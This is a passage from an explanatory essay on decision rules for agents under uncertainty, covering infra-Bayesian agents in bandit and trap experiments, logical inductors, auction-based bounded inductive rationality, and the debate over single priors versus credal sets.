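Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. In one test, it chose between an option that paid $1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another that paid $1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism could change the probabilities every round. The agent always chose the second option because it guaranteed an average of at least 40 cents per round, compared with 30 cents for the first. It would have kept choosing the second option even if the first had consistently paid more.

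Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary could make the first option look attractive and then cut its payoff as soon as the agent switched. But if there were no adversary, the agent could lose up to 30 cents per round forever. This loss would be due to the agent's hypotheses as much as to worst-case choice. Appel and Kosoy's learner could eventually exploit the first option if its hypothesis class included "the first option pays at least 65 cents on average" and this were true.

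A second experiment included a trap. One option paid $1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, the option more likely to pay also carried a small chance of losing $1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which option was more likely to pay and worst-case reasoning for whether the world was risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always chose the option with the highest expected value.

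| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a 99% prior on risk | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a 1% prior on risk | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with a 1% prior on risk | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent was far safer than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's, equivalent to choosing the worse option 99 times and losing 0.4 each time. Thompson sampling barely helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, whose catastrophe rate was still 64.5%.

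The same agent also played a version of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contained $1, and an opaque box contained $10 only if a predictor expected the agent to leave the transparent box. The agent correctly took only the opaque box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate. But Aryal and colleagues had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it did not have to learn anything.

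### Probabilities that no efficient trader can exploit

Infra-Bayesian agents have to calculate the worst case, which may be too hard, leaving them with the logical uncertainty described in the fourth section. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats the agent's probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so if the agent's probability is 40%, anyone can buy or sell the share for 40 cents. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

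Among other things, this condition means that the price must eventually settle. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low, sell high and earn 20 cents each time. The price also can't settle at zero unless the statement is provably false. Otherwise, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, the next for at most 25 cents, and so on, spending no more than a dollar in total to acquire an unlimited number of shares that might each pay $1. So a logical inductor can't make the mistake about an open mathematical question that Agent C made in the first section, when it gave the 0.6 coin zero weight and could never recover.

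Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the condition, but call it "ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't make decisions. Its good behaviour may also take a very long time to appear. No program can compute, for every provable statement, how long the price will take to come close to $1. Such a program could be used to decide which statements are provable, which no algorithm can do. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) likewise notes that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a task will need.

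In games, logical inductors of similar strength should approach a correlated equilibrium, according to *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*. In such an equilibrium, no player gains by changing its action, given what that action reveals about what the others will do. The result holds only if each player treats its own choice as giving no information about the others' choices. It can fail if one inductor is powerful enough to simulate the other. In a version of matching pennies where losing with heads is less bad than losing with tails, the weaker player ends up playing heads almost every time, because it can fool its opponent only when it explores at random.

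The same post gives an informal example with Chicken. One inductor starts with a rich trader that pushes it to drive straight on even days, and the other starts with a rich trader that does the same on odd days. Each inductor learns to swerve on the other's days, and the pattern probably continues after the traders run out of money. The pattern therefore depends on how much money the traders had at the start, which plays much the same role as a prior. If both inductors had started with traders for even days, they would presumably have crashed until one learned to swerve.

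Players can reach correlated equilibria with a much simpler rule. In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell have each player switch actions with a probability proportional to its regret at not having played the alternative before. With probability 1, the overall frequencies of play converge to the set of correlated equilibria. The players don't need a prior over one another's strategies. However, the result concerns only long-run frequencies and doesn't determine which equilibrium play approaches.

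### An auction between hypotheses

An agent could try to maximise expected value using a logical inductor's probabilities. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) explain in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that this fails because the agent would need reliable probabilities for the results of actions it doesn't take. They don't think rationality should require random exploration, which could supply those probabilities.

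To illustrate the difficulty, they offer an agent a choice between 50 cents and a box. The box contains $1 if the agent's program chooses the 50 cents, and otherwise it is empty. If the agent knew what its program would choose, it would want to choose the other option, so no agent can both know its own choice and always choose what looks best.

Their theory instead judges an agent over a long series of decisions. Each hypothesis recommends an option and predicts its reward. The agent makes its own estimate each time, and these estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it, and may continue to reject it only if the rewards fall further and further short of its predictions.

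An auction is one way to meet these conditions. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but can't bid more money than it has. The winner pays its bid, the agent follows its recommendation, and the winner receives the reward. In the example with the box, suppose one hypothesis recommends the box, promises 90 cents and starts with $1.80. It wins twice, receives nothing and runs out of money. A hypothesis that recommends the certain option can then bid 50 cents, get 50 cents back and keep winning. Every hypothesis also receives small allowances, so the agent eventually tries the failed one again.

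These allowances are another kind of prior. In one schedule that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, hypothesis i gets 1/(n·i²) dollars in round n. Suppose the first hypothesis reliably earns 50 cents, while the tenth recommends an option that would always pay 90 cents. The tenth can't outbid the first until it has saved 50 cents, which takes about 3 × 10^21 rounds. If the allowance is 1/(√n·i²) instead, saving that much takes about 660 rounds. Both schedules satisfy the theory's conditions, but in practice an agent using the first schedule would never discover the better option.

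An agent that covers every hypothesis computable within some time limit must also exceed that limit itself. This resembles the fifth section's result that best responses can fall outside the class of opponents a player considers. Two such agents can still play each other, because the theory doesn't require either to have an accurate hypothesis about the other.

In the long run, each player gets at least the most it could guarantee with a single fixed action. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than this, some pair of such agents will come as close to it as you like. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one such pattern, even though each agent cares only about the current round. Players who minimise regret in the usual sense end up defecting instead. The theorem shows only that some cooperating pair exists, so separately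 designed agents would still face Clifton's problem of selecting an equilibrium.

### Mistakes that end the learning

The guarantees for all these rules concern the long run and offer little protection against a fatal early mistake. Suppose an agent faces two doors it can't tell apart. One leads to a reward of 1 every round, and the other destroys the agent. Over T rounds, an agent that opens a door at random has an expected regret of about T/2, and one that opens neither has a regret of T. No learner can make regret grow more slowly than T, so this pair of hypotheses isn't learnable. Appel and Kosoy's results for worlds with several states avoid such cases because every episode starts from the same state.

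Bounded inductive rationality has the same weakness. If a hypothesis predicts the maximum reward for driving off a cliff, an agent that expects less must eventually test it. Afterwards every option might give no reward, yet the agent could still satisfy the definition, much as BayesExp could in the second section. To avoid the cliff, an agent needs some reason to think beforehand that it is dangerous. Worst-case reasoning can provide one, as in the trap experiment, but an agent that treated every untested action as dangerous would never do anything new.

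Partial hypotheses also need to be true. An agent can always include the hypothesis that anything might happen, but that hypothesis guarantees nothing beyond the worst possible reward. A more specific hypothesis guarantees more but is more likely to be false. Appel and Kosoy's learner also gives each hypothesis an initial share of the wealth, so a designer has to choose the partial hypotheses and their weights.

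### The case for a single prior

Defenders of precise priors think credal sets add complexity that nobody has shown to be necessary. The experiments above give them some support. A Bayesian with the right prior matched the infra-Bayesian agent in risky worlds, and a uniform prior would have led to the same choice between the two changing options. On this view, a designer who is worried about disasters should give them more prior weight or a lower value, and needn't abandon averages.

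Critics reply that for some questions no single number seems justified, such as the probability that in 1,000 years a superintelligence from Earth will have values close to those of people alive today. Somebody who answers 30% may find it hard to explain why 40% would misrepresent the evidence. Perhaps no unique probability fits what they know, or perhaps one does and they can only approximate it. Either way, they have good reason not to commit permanently to the first number they write down.

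Arguments from axioms don't settle whether an agent should use a single distribution or a set of them. Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge a substantial body of theory in favour of a single distribution, but point out that other natural axioms lead to worst-case choice over a set. A credal set can also be as arbitrary as a prior. In the game of Chicken, the result depended on whether the limit was 20% or 30%, and an agent that couldn't justify a single probability might find that limit just as hard to justify. The infra-Bayesian agent in the trap experiment suggests a reasonable compromise. It averaged where it had a sensible prior and considered the worst case only for the possibility of a trap.

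Nobody appears to have tried any of these rules in a capable AI system. Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only problems with a few outcomes, a small set of hypotheses and no changing state, and its regret still grows in proportion to time. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether their theory can help build better real systems.

A trained system might acquire some of these abilities without an explicit rule. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* suggests that an algorithm might be able to model a human mind even if the wider world is too complex for it to model. By imitating people, it could reason sensibly about situations that its own learning method couldn't handle. But Kosoy thought it would be hard to extend such a system far beyond human ability, because it would still lack methods for learning directly from a world it couldn't fully model.
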